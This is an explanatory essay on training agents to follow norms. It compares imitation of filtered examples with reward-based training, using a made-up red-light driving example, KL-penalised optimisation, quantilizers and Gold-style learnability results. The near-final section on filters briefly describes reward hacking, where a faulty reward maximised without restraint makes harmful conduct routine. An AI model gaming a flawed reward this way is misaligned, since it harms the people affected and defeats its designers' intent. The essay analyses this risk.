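# Learning good conduct from selected examples or from an explicit reward

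## What is the difference between learning from selected examples and learning from a reward?

A norm is a standard that requires, permits or forbids some conduct in a given kind of situation. Stopping at red lights is a norm, and so is refusing to help a stranger poison somebody. Engineers can train an artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot, to follow a norm in two main ways. They can collect examples of conduct, remove the ones that break the norm, and train the agent to reproduce the rest. Or they can score both good and bad conduct and train the agent to get higher scores. When nobody knows how to write a rule for the scores, people can compare pieces of conduct two at a time, and a program can fit scores to their answers.

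Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often trained in both ways. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as imitation of examples first, then training on a reward. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the recipe for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used about 10,000 examples for imitation, then comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then 31,000 prompts for the reward stage. A finished system mixes the effects of both kinds of training, so it is easier to see what each contributes in a toy case.

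### A thousand recorded drives

Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 drives through the same town. In 900, the driver follows every rule. In the other 100, the driver runs a red light, which saves a minute but causes a crash 1% of the time. The figures are made up. To keep the arithmetic easy, every drive passes exactly one red light, and the drives are otherwise alike.

Each recording can serve as a demonstration, an example of conduct that a learner trains to reproduce. The base distribution is the full set of 1,000 drives before any are removed, one in ten of which includes running a red light. A filter selects which demonstrations stay in training. It can be a written rule, a person reviewing the recordings, or a program. The acceptance rate is the share of demonstrations the filter keeps. A filter that removes only the 100 red-light drives has an acceptance rate of 90%.

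Imitation means training a learner to be likely to take the demonstrated actions in the situations where they occurred. Researchers also call this behavioural cloning, or supervised fine-tuning when the learner is a language model already trained on general text. The textbook chapter *Learning from imitation* gives the example of driving. A person drives while a computer logs the camera and lidar readings and the movements of the wheel and gears, and a model then learns to predict the movements from the readings. The aim is to copy the driver's behaviour as closely as possible, whatever the driver was trying to achieve.

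A reward is a number that someone assigns to conduct. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward, and changes to make its average reward as large as possible. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold. Andrew Barto, a founder of the field, stresses that such a learner must actively try alternatives and compare the evaluations they receive. A preference judgement is a statement that one piece of conduct is better than another.

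So the same 1,000 drives can lead to quite different training material. The imitator gets only the 900 clean drives. The reinforcement learner gets a score based on time and crashes, and a simulator or, less safely, a real road to practise on. A learner that trains on preference judgements gets pairs of drives with the better one marked.

### What the imitator maximises

Write s for a situation, such as approaching a red light, and a for an action, such as braking. The learner's policy, π(a | s; θ), is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The letter θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the learner, and training means searching for values of θ that make the following sum as large as possible:

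L(θ) = Σ log π(a | s; θ)

The sum runs over every pair of situation and action in the kept demonstrations. L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the learner, in the recorded situations, would do exactly what the drivers did.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a practical reason for the logarithm. The probability of a whole drive is the chance of the starting situation, times the chance of the first action, times the chance that the road then develops as it did, and so on for each later step. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The terms for the road do not depend on θ, so they add up to a constant that training can ignore, leaving only the action probabilities. The same formula covers language models, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece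 of a word.

Now put in the drives. Let p be the learner's probability of stopping at the light. If nobody filters the data, the part of the sum that concerns the light is

900 log p + 100 log(1 − p)

and it peaks at p = 0.9. A faithful imitator of the whole collection runs one red light in ten, just like the town's drivers. With the 100 red-light drives gone, the expression shrinks to 900 log p. That is about −95 at p = 0.9 and about −9 at p = 0.99 (in natural logarithms), and it keeps rising toward zero as p approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the learner toward always stopping.

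It does so indirectly, though, because the expression 900 log p has no term for running the light. The probability of running it falls only because the probability of stopping rises and the two must add up to one. No step of the procedure involves a judgement that running is bad. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) makes the general point that behavioural cloning neither assumes nor requires access to a reward function.

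### What the reinforcement learner maximises

The objective of reinforcement learning is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ (tau) is one complete drive, R(τ) is the reward for that drive, and E is the average over the drives that the learner itself produces when its adjustable numbers are θ. Lambert gives a fuller version that adds up the rewards from every step, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For language models, trainers usually leave out the discount (γ = 1) and give one score to the whole answer.

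An important difference between the two methods is whose conduct they average over. Imitation uses prepared examples, whereas reinforcement learning, in the form that Jiang and colleagues describe, updates the model from its own output. A model learning to drive by reinforcement therefore has to run some red lights to find out what reward that brings.

Suppose the designers score a drive by the minutes it saves and subtract C minutes for a crash. Stopping at the light scores 0. Running it saves one minute but causes a crash one time in a hundred, so it scores 1 − 0.01 × C on average. If C is 10,000, the average is −99, and the learner will learn to stop. The two actions score the same when C is 100, and if the designers set C any lower, running the light scores higher than stopping.

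This score does not penalise running red lights. The learner stops because crashes lose points, and at a junction where it could be sure of not crashing, it would score higher by driving through. Designers who care about the rule itself can subtract points for running the light, whether or not there is a crash. A reward can therefore express a norm directly, but only if someone thinks to include it.

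Language models begin reinforcement learning with considerable skill, which training can destroy if it optimises for reward without restraint. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. Lambert describes β as the strength of this constraint. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freely it can pursue reward.

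### Scores from comparisons

Almost anyone can say which of two pieces of conduct is better, even though often nobody can say how many points each deserves. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) compares demonstration data with preference data using the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration data contain one answer, a polite apology with a new deadline. The preference data pair that answer with a worse one, which tells the student to use being busy as an excuse and let the professor deal with it. A model trained on the demonstration learns to produce the polite reply, while a model trained on the pair also gets an example of a poor reply, labelled as the worse of the two.

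Turning such judgements into scores takes a model of how people judge. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of A and B, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each item's true score plus some random error and picks the item with the higher total. They also assume that the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution.

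The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each drive has a 50% chance of being preferred. If judges prefer a clean drive to a red-light drive 90% of the time, the clean drive's score is about 2.2 higher, and if they prefer it 99% of the time, about 4.6 higher. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Comparisons alone therefore can't separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. For example, a judge can pick the better of two drives even when both run a red light.

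Training chooses the scores that make the recorded judgements as likely as possible, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. *RENEW* (2026) applies the formula to pairs of trajectory segments, the form that pairs of drives would need, and includes a label for ties. The 900 clean drives and the 100 others allow 90,000 mixed pairs, but a program would need only a fraction of them because it can learn to score drives that no judge has compared. The fitted scores then replace R in the expected-reward objective, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. (Some methods skip the separate scores and adjust the learner directly from the pairs.) According to Lambert, a distinct feature of this kind of training is that it shows a model which responses to avoid.

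Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's demonstrations to look for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. *Learning from imitation* distinguishes this from cloning because the result is a guess about the expert's goal, which a learner could pursue by other means. There is always more than one reward that fits. For instance, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no other behaviour would score higher.

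### What the filter looks at

So far the filter has dropped exactly the drives that broke the rule. Real filters check for different things, so two filters can keep very different sets of drives from the same recordings.

A filter can judge the act, such as whether the driver ran a red light. This filter removes all 100 offending drives, including the 99 or so that ended well. It requires a norm that can be checked and recordings that show whether the driver broke it. Chatbot trainers mostly have to filter this way because they rarely find out what a reader did with an answer. In the procedure that Lambert calls rejection sampling, a model writes several candidate answers, a second model that imitates human preferences scores them, and only the high-scoring answers are used for fine-tuning.

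A filter can instead judge the outcome, such as whether anyone got hurt. That test would remove about one of the 1,000 drives. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes such a filter as a weight on each term of the imitation objective, equal to 1 if the recorded attempt scored above some threshold and 0 if it did not. In a common variant, the trainer keeps a fixed percentage of the attempts, those with the highest total reward. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) notes that this approach can do no better than the best performance the dataset can support. A filter of this kind already resembles a reward, and Qin and Springenberg (2025) argue in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that the resemblance is mathematical.

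The filter can also select examples by who produced them, for instance by whether the person is a good driver. *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (2023) describes a case from robotics, where recordings of a robot pushing and lifting objects mixed the work of an expert with that of weaker controllers. The researchers first trained a program to pick out the expert's episodes, then trained a second program to imitate only those.

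The effect of filtering by person depends on how the red-light offences are spread across drivers. Suppose 20 drivers recorded 50 drives each. If four of them committed all the offences, 25 apiece, dropping those four removes 200 drives, half of which contain no offence. If all 20 ran the light five times each, no driver stands out, and the filter either keeps every offence or discards every drive. However, this filter needs no list of rules. It can preserve a good driver's habits that nobody has thought to write down, such as slowing near a school, but it also preserves any bad habits that driver has.

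### Can an imitator learn a prohibition?

In the cleanest case, the filter by act, the imitator learns from 900 law-abiding drives, and nothing in them marks any act as wrong. The recordings would look the same if the law forbade running a red light, if a barrier made it impossible, or if no driver in that town had ever been in a hurry. The reinforcement learner, by contrast, has run red lights and received low scores for it, provided its designers set a sensible penalty for crashes. The learner with the marked pairs has comparisons in which the drive that runs a red light is usually marked as worse.

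The imitator may still have learned the prohibition in the weak sense that it stops at red lights like the recorded ones. But people usually expect a driver who knows that running a red light is forbidden to stop at unfamiliar junctions too, to stop even when running the light would save an hour instead of a minute, and to tell forbidden actions from merely unusual ones. The 900 clean drives contain no forbidden actions and no labels that separate the forbidden from the rare. The imitator could therefore learn the prohibition in this fuller sense only from the pattern of what the drivers did, from what it learned before it saw the drives, or from assumptions that its designers built in.

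## Is a filter on examples a reward in another form?

Any yes/no filter is also a scoring rule that gives 1 point to the conduct it keeps and 0 to the conduct it removes. An engineer could instead use the rule that removed the 100 red-light drives as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training on the filtered examples and training on the reward have closely related targets. They differ in what happens when the filter is wrong, and this difference matters more for teaching a norm than the similarity does.

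### Imitation raises a floor under the reward

Let b(τ) be the probability of drive τ in the base distribution, and let f(τ) be the filter's verdict, 1 for keep and 0 for remove. The acceptance rate is Z = Σ b(τ) f(τ), summed over all possible drives. The kept drives then follow the filtered distribution:

q(τ) = b(τ) f(τ) / Z

Removed drives have probability zero. Every kept drive becomes 1/Z times as likely as before, so the relative probabilities of kept drives don't change.

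Now use f as a reward. If π(τ; θ) is the probability that the learner produces drive τ, its expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(τ; θ) f(τ)

This is the learner's own acceptance rate, the chance that one of its drives would pass the filter. To connect it with imitation, keep only the drives that occur in q, all of which have f = 1, and multiply and divide each term by q(τ):

J(θ) ≥ Σ q(τ) × [π(τ; θ) / q(τ)]

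The sign is ≥ because the learner might also do acceptable things that no recorded driver did, and those would only add to J. The right-hand side is an average over the kept drives. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms therefore gives

log J(θ) ≥ Σ q(τ) log [π(τ; θ) / q(τ)] = Σ q(τ) log π(τ; θ) − Σ q(τ) log q(τ)

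The last sum does not contain θ, so training can't change it. The sum before it is the average log-likelihood of the kept drives, which is what an imitator maximises. Imitating the kept examples therefore raises a lower bound on the log of the acceptance rate. If the imitator is perfect, π equals q, so the bound is log 1 = 0 and every drive passes.

The floor can rise without the reward rising, though. Suppose half the clean drives cross the river by a bridge and half by a tunnel, and a learner that always stops at red lights takes the bridge 90% of the time. Its acceptance rate is 100%. But the ratios π/q are 1.8 for the bridge and 0.2 for the tunnel, their logarithms average about −0.51, and the floor guarantees an acceptance rate of only 60%. Neglecting the tunnel lowers the likelihood the learner gives to the clean drives, but it doesn't lower the yes/no reward, which is the same for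 both routes.

Qin and Springenberg derive their version of this result from a different inequality, x ≥ 1 + log x, which gives a lower bound on J itself instead of its logarithm. The part of the bound that training can change is again the log-likelihood of the kept examples, multiplied by Z. They point out that the bound becomes looser as the learner moves away from the base distribution. With a filter that keeps one drive in five, the lower bound on a perfect imitator's acceptance rate is only about 52%, while the true rate is 100%.

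Other papers have found a reward even in imitation without a filter. *GFT* (2026) rewrites the imitation of one example as reinforcement learning in which the learner scores 1 only if it reproduces the example exactly, and each success is multiplied by one over its probability. A match with a one in a thousand chance therefore counts a thousand times. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so a reward can be extracted from the fine-tuned model's probabilities.

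These identities are correct, but they add no information about the norm. A reward computed from an imitator's probabilities can't distinguish forbidden conduct from conduct that is merely unusual.

### Penalised reward training has the filtered distribution as a limit

For the penalty of strength β that keeps a language model near its starting point, the standard measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖b) = Σ π(τ) log [π(τ) / b(τ)], which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

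Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β KL(π‖b)

where r(τ) is the reward. To find the best possible π, define a target distribution

t(τ) = b(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / N

where N is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting b = N t exp(−r/β) into the objective cancels the rewards and leaves

β log N − β KL(π‖t)

Only the second term depends on the learner, and it is largest when π = t. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula for t as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and t as the posterior.

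Let the reward be 0 for conduct that passes the filter and minus infinity for conduct that fails it. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−∞) = 0, the target becomes b(τ) f(τ) / N, and N must equal Z. This is the filtered distribution q. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Its ideal distribution gives cursing texts probability zero and leaves all the others in their original proportions.

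A finite deduction makes red-light drives rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If a drive loses 3β points for running a red light, the share of such drives at the optimum falls from 10% to about 0.55%, and if it loses 5β points, to about 0.07%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty for departing from the base model produces a modest update.

Imitation of filtered examples and penalised reward training can have exactly the same optimum, but they measure distance from it in opposite directions, so a learner that cannot reach it may end up in a different place under each method. For example, a car's camera might be too blurry to tell a red light from a green arrow at a junction where the two are equally common. The drivers in the filtered examples stop at every red light and drive on at nearly every arrow. An imitator using this camera will stop about half the time,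 and so will run about half the red lights. Perfect filtering therefore does not guarantee that the imitator obeys the rule, even at the junctions in the recordings. With an infinite deduction for running a red light, the penalised learner has to stop every time, which it can do provided drivers in the base distribution occasionally stopped at arrows too.

The theorem also describes optimisation that has run to completion, which real training may never do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance.

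### How much more likely can a hidden harm become?

Suppose some drivers pass cyclists too closely, and the recordings don't show it. Of 100,000 drives, 100 contain a close pass, a rate of 0.1%. The filter keeps the quickest 20,000 drives that obey the traffic lights, so Z = 0.2. In the worst case, close passes save time and the filter keeps all 100 of those drives. The rate among the kept drives is then 100 in 20,000, or 0.5%.

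It can't be higher, whatever the filter looks at. For any event E, the filtered probability is the sum of b(τ) f(τ) / Z over the drives in which E happens, and f is never more than 1. Therefore

q(E) ≤ b(E) / Z

No event becomes more than 1/Z times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Likewise, the average of any nonnegative penalty rises by at most a factor of 1/Z. If close passes are independent of speed and traffic lights, their rate stays at about 0.1%.

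Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this arithmetic to design artificial agents that she called quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by how well they serve its goal, takes a top fraction such as the best fifth, and picks at random from those, in proportion to their frequency in the base distribution. Taking the best fifth amounts to applying a filter with Z = 0.2 when the agent acts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the motive with an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximises this goal disregards whether it causes a crash, because the goal doesn't take crashes into account.

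Pure reward maximisation has no limit of this kind. If the yes/no filter is the reward, a learner that drives quickly and legally but passes every cyclist too closely scores 1 every time, the same as a careful learner. Nothing in the objective prevents the rate of close passes from rising from 0.1% to 100%. If the reward increases with speed and close passes save time, then close passes increase the reward. Korbak and colleagues make a related point about language models. Without a penalty for leaving the base model, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

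In theory, the penalty restores a limit on how much more likely an event can become. With a yes/no reward, the optimum is a mixture of the base distribution and the filtered one, so the 1/Z limit also applies for any β above zero. With graded rewards, the guarantee is much weaker. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an event can become up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely.

The 1/Z limit is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if the base is already dangerous. At Z = 0.2, a harm that occurs in 20% of the base conduct could occur in all of the filtered conduct. It also assumes perfect imitation, and a learner that makes mistakes can do things that no driver ever did. The limit applies to whatever unit the filter judges, so if the filter judges each decision separately, the limit multiplies with every decision. An agent that picks from the best fifth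 of its options at each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence almost ten million (5¹⁰) times as likely.

### Filtering more than once

After one round, an engineer might let the learner drive, filter its drives, and train it again on those that pass. If the filter uses the same exact rule and the imitation was perfect, every drive the learner produces already passes. The acceptance rate is then 1, so dividing by it leaves the distribution unchanged.

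The result is different if the standard rises each round. Suppose every round keeps the quickest fifth of the current learner's drives. After k rounds, an event can be up to 1/Zᵏ, or 5ᵏ, times as likely as at the start. The ceiling on the close-pass rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% over four rounds, and in the fifth it passes 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Four rounds are equivalent to a single filter that keeps one drive in 625, and they weaken the safety guarantee by the same amount. However, the single filter would need a huge collection to leave enough examples, while repeated rounds can use a smaller one because each new learner supplies fresh drives like those that survived the last round.

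The effect of a filter that depends partly on luck also compounds. Qin and Springenberg describe a machine with two levers, where the right lever always pays out and the left one pays out half the time. The recorded player picks between them at random. Keeping only the pulls that paid out leaves twice as many right pulls as left, so the imitator pulls right 2/3 of the time and wins 5/6 of the time. A reward maximiser would always pull right. They attribute the gap to the imitator's inability to learn from failures, which the filter removed.

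Each round of filtering halves the odds of pulling left, so the share of left pulls falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and eventually almost nothing. In this case repeated filtering approaches reward maximisation, though it can be very slow. In the town's recordings, a filter that removes only drives that end in a crash keeps 99% of the red-light drives, so halving the odds of running a light would take about 69 rounds.

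Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to give more weight during training to the kept examples that have become more likely under the current learner. On the lever machine, this recovers the best strategy from the same filtered data. A language model trained this way on 1,000 curated examples scored 66.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary imitation, a difference of three correct answers out of 30.

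The advantage has not appeared in every test. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which promotes a competing way of weighting examples called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, reports that Qin and Springenberg's method sometimes did worse than plain imitation. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that Dynamic Fine-Tuning let models drift steadily away from the base model. After training on 10,000 examples, the model averaged 29.2% on medical questions, below the base model's 31.4%. Adding a penalty for drifting raised the average to 42.0%. Weighting examples brings imitation closer to reward maximisation, and seems to bring back the need to restrain drift.

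Repeated filtering is common with language models. In expert iteration, a model attempts many problems, a checker keeps the successful attempts, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes two main ways to build examples for imitation, which are training a model repeatedly on its own output and copying successful attempts from a stronger model.

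Engineers often run these methods for several rounds with the same checker, such as a test of whether the final answer is right, although by the argument above the later rounds should achieve nothing. Later rounds probably help because imitation is far from perfect. A model that imitates its solutions to easy problems may get better at harder ones, and so produce correct attempts that were missing from the previous round. This is useful for mathematics, but it also means that the model's conduct is no longer just a reweighted version of the base model's, so the 1/Z limit doesn't strictly apply.

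*Agent Q* (2024) observes that in such methods only the limited number of rounds keeps the model close to where it began, and that they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. To avoid drift, *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, starts every round from the same base model and trains it on all the verified examples collected so far. That should stop imitation errors from accumulating in the model itself, but the selection still compounds through the data if later examples come from models shaped by earlier rounds. After these rounds, *CUA-Master* switches to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau in ability.

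### Dropping failures or pushing them down

A trainer can leave a failed attempt out of training or use it to make similar attempts less likely. In the simplest setting, the two choices have the same effect on average.

Reinforcement learning adjusts θ along the gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest:

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log π(τ; θ)]

The expected gradient is an average over fresh attempts by the current learner. Subtracting a constant c from every reward changes it by −c × E[∇log π(τ; θ)], which is zero because the learner's probabilities always add up to one. So rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, where only successes contribute to the gradient, give the same expected gradient as rewards of 0 and −1, where only failures contribute and are made less likely.

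To check this on the red light, suppose the learner has a single adjustable number θ and stops with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. At p = 0.9, rewarding only the stops gives an average update of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and punishing only the failures gives the same amount, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

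The averages don't show noise, which matters when the number of attempts is limited. One attempt's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.03 if the trainer uses only successes and 0.27 if the trainer uses only failures, because failures are rare and each one moves θ a lot. At p = 0.1 the figures swap. The learner therefore gets a steadier signal from whichever outcome is more common.

On fixed recordings, even the averages differ. Dropping the 100 red-light drives leaves 900 log p, whose gradient is 900 × (1 − p) and shrinks as the learner improves. Penalizing those drives instead gives 900 log p − 100 log(1 − p), whose gradient is 900 × (1 − p) + 100 × p. At p = 0.999, the first gradient is 0.9 and the second is 100.8. A learner this good would run about one light in 1,000 fresh drives, but the second gradient stays large because the old recordings still contain 100 failures.

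Le Roux and colleagues show that this objective has no upper limit, since the trainer can always gain by making a recorded failure still less likely. A language model uses the same parameters for all its behaviour, so pushing failures down without limit eventually wrecks the model. Leaving failures out is stable, but it keeps the model close to the recorded conduct and limits how much it can improve before it needs new attempts. Their compromise trains fully on successes and gives each failure less weight as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on school mathematics problems kept improving as the data grew stale, while using failures without this reduction made the model substantially worse. The experiment did not test whether marked failures also teach a model to avoid harm.

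### A filter is a specification

Using a filter instead of a reward still requires someone to define good conduct, whether by writing a rule, instructing reviewers or training a program to make the decisions, and any of these can be wrong. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or the learner may not reach the target. Better imitation helps only with the second problem. Their paper happens to contain a small example of the first. In the formula for a chatbot that must never curse, the filter as printed equals 1 for texts that contain a curse and 0 for all others, so a program that followed it exactly would keep only the texts with curses.

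A filter can also reject too much. A rule that removes every drive through a red light also removes the driver who edged over the line to let an ambulance through. The 1/Z limit doesn't prevent this, because it caps how common an act can become but not how rare. The perfect imitator will never cross the line to make way for an ambulance, no matter how many drivers in the base distribution did.

When a filter wrongly accepts some harmful conduct, a learner that perfectly imitates one round of filtered examples produces that conduct at no more than 1/Z times its base rate, where Z is the fraction of examples the filter accepts. If a trainer uses the same faulty rule as a reward and maximises it without restraint, the harmful conduct can become the learner's regular behaviour, as happens in reward hacking. This advantage of imitation depends on serious harms already being rare in the base distribution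 and on the filter not being too strict.

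## Can a learner work out what is forbidden from permitted examples alone?

The 900 clean drives don't show which of the missing acts are forbidden. Running a red light is missing because it is forbidden, but stopping on the bridge to look at the view may be legal and missing only because no driver that month wanted to.

A learner can sometimes tell these cases apart, but only if it knows something the examples don't contain, such as how someone selected them or what the drivers were trying to achieve. The oldest results on this problem come from research on whether a language learner can work out which sentences are incorrect from correct sentences alone.

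### Why permitted examples never refute a lax rule

In 1967 Mark Gold analysed this question as a game, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes. A teacher secretly picks one set from a list of candidate sets that the learner knows. The teacher then shows members of that set one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses which set the teacher picked. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It never sees an item from outside the set, and nobody tells it when a guess is wrong.

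Gold proved that no learner can always succeed, even when the candidates are fairly simple languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a proof using sequences of whole numbers, and the same argument works with speed limits. Suppose cars have no top speed, and the limit may be any whole number of km/h, or there may be no limit. The teacher repeatedly shows drives at speeds up to 50 until the learner guesses a limit of 50. A learner that always succeeds must eventually guess this, because 50 may be the true limit. The teacher then adds a drive at 51, repeats the examples until the learner guesses 51, and continues in the same way. If the learner never guesses the highest speed shown at some stage, it fails in the case where that speed is the true limit. If it always does, the teacher ends up showing every speed, so there is no limit, and the learner never stops making wrong guesses.

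The proof relies on the fact that permitted examples can refute a rule that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. One legal drive at 51 refutes a limit of 50, but no legal drive can refute the theory that everything is allowed. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes how this affects a learner that works down its list and keeps the first candidate that fits. If a candidate that is too broad comes before the true one, the learner gets stuck on it.

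The impossibility depends on an infinite list of candidates. With a finite list, a learner can always eventually reach the right candidate by guessing one that fits the examples so far and contains no narrower candidate that also fits. Such a learner would assume that running red lights is forbidden until it saw somebody do it legally. But it could not know, after any fixed number of examples, that its current guess was right.

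### Staying within a rule without knowing it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the set to producing new members of it. They proved that this is possible for any collection of infinite sets that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, including collections on which Gold's learner must fail. After some finite point, everything the learner produces is valid, but it cannot tell when it has reached that point.

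The method works by keeping the learner's choices narrow. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains it, the learner discards every candidate set that an example contradicts. From the rest it builds a chain in which each candidate lies inside all the earlier ones, and it produces something new from the innermost candidate it has reached so far. Once enough examples have arrived, the true set is in the chain and contains every candidate after it. From then on, the learner produces only permitted things, even if it never finds out which candidate is true.

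If the list of candidates is finite, the learner can stick to items allowed by every candidate that fits the examples so far. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know whether the law allows turning right on red can choose never to do it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the number of examples the learner needs can then be fixed in advance.

A learner that stays within what is allowed may lose breadth, drawing its output from an ever smaller part of the permitted set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful method must lose breadth, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) takes up that question. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work found producing the full range of valid items to be harder than producing some of them, and in certain cases as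 hard as identifying the set.

Karbasi and colleagues studied a different task, in which a detector is given only true statements and must decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. They proved that a detector can do this exactly when a learner could win Gold's game on the same list. If we had such a detector, we could use it to win Gold's game by giving it each candidate set as if the set were a model's output. The examples would rule out every candidate that omits a valid item, and the detector would rule out every candidate that includes an invalid one. The first candidate to pass both tests would be the true set. Since no learner can win Gold's game in general, no detector can succeed in general either.

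Labels remove the difficulty. If the teacher goes through all possible statements and marks each as true or false, every false statement will eventually be marked, and the detector need only raise the alarm when the model can produce one of them. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That seems a little generous, since no group of human reviewers labels every possible statement, and the paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs. The result on unlabelled examples applies more easily to conduct. Someone who has watched only legal driving may be able to drive legally but still be unable to certify that another car is being driven legally.

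### A driver cannot choose the junction

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result about producing valid items depends on the learner being free to choose what it produces, which lets it keep to safe items. Drivers and chatbots don't have that freedom. A car has to deal with the junction in front of it, and a chatbot with the question it has been asked.

Even when a learner has only two candidate rulebooks, no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer. Suppose the rulebooks agree about every junction with working lights, but when the lights have failed, one requires drivers to stop and the other requires them to keep moving so that traffic doesn't back up. A million drives through working lights fit both rulebooks equally well, but no act at a broken light satisfies both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make this argument with strings of letters. Their two candidate languages agree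 on every string that begins with a, but for strings that begin with b, one allows only odd lengths and the other only even lengths. The teacher shows any number of strings beginning with a, then asks the learner to complete one that begins with b. An example of the missing kind would show the learner which rule is right, but a car may reach its first broken light before it has seen one.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, found an encouraging limit on how often a learner shown only correct answers must go wrong. In the simplest version of their setting, the learner has a list of candidate rules, each of which specifies the correct answers to every question. It must answer each question as it comes, and then it sees one correct answer, which may differ from its own. It is not told whether its own answer was also correct.

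Their learner takes a weighted vote. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. When it sees the correct answer, it deletes the rules that would have counted that answer as wrong. It then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that would have rejected the learner's own answer, even though it doesn't know whether its answer was wrong.

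The total weight never goes up. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rules that reject its answer but accept the demonstrated one can weigh no more than the rules that accept its answer and reject the demonstrated one. Doubling the first group therefore adds no more than deleting the second group takes away. Meanwhile, each real mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, which no correct demonstration can delete. After M mistakes the true rule weighs 2^M, and this can't exceed the starting total, which is the number of rules. So

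M ≤ log₂(number of rules)

With 1,024 candidate rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it faces. For some lists of 1,024 rules, a plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make over 500 mistakes.

The bound is useful only if the rules connect one situation to another. If each of 1,000 junctions had its own unrelated rule with two possibilities, there would be 2^1000 combinations and the bound would allow 1,000 mistakes, one per junction. The bound also holds only if the true rule is on the list. Even ten mistakes may be far too many if a mistake can kill somebody.

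Joshi and colleagues also show that maximising likelihood, which is how imitation works, can fail in this setting where the vote succeeds. Suppose one rule allows only stopping, the other allows both stopping and driving on, and all the demonstrations show cars stopping. A policy that stops at every recorded junction and drives on at every other one fits the examples as well as any policy can. The vote would choose to stop, since both rules allow it. The counterexample assumes that the imitator can treat every junction separately. A real neural network tends to generalise to similar junctions, so it will often do better, but maximising the likelihood of the recorded acts doesn't guarantee this.

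### The size principle

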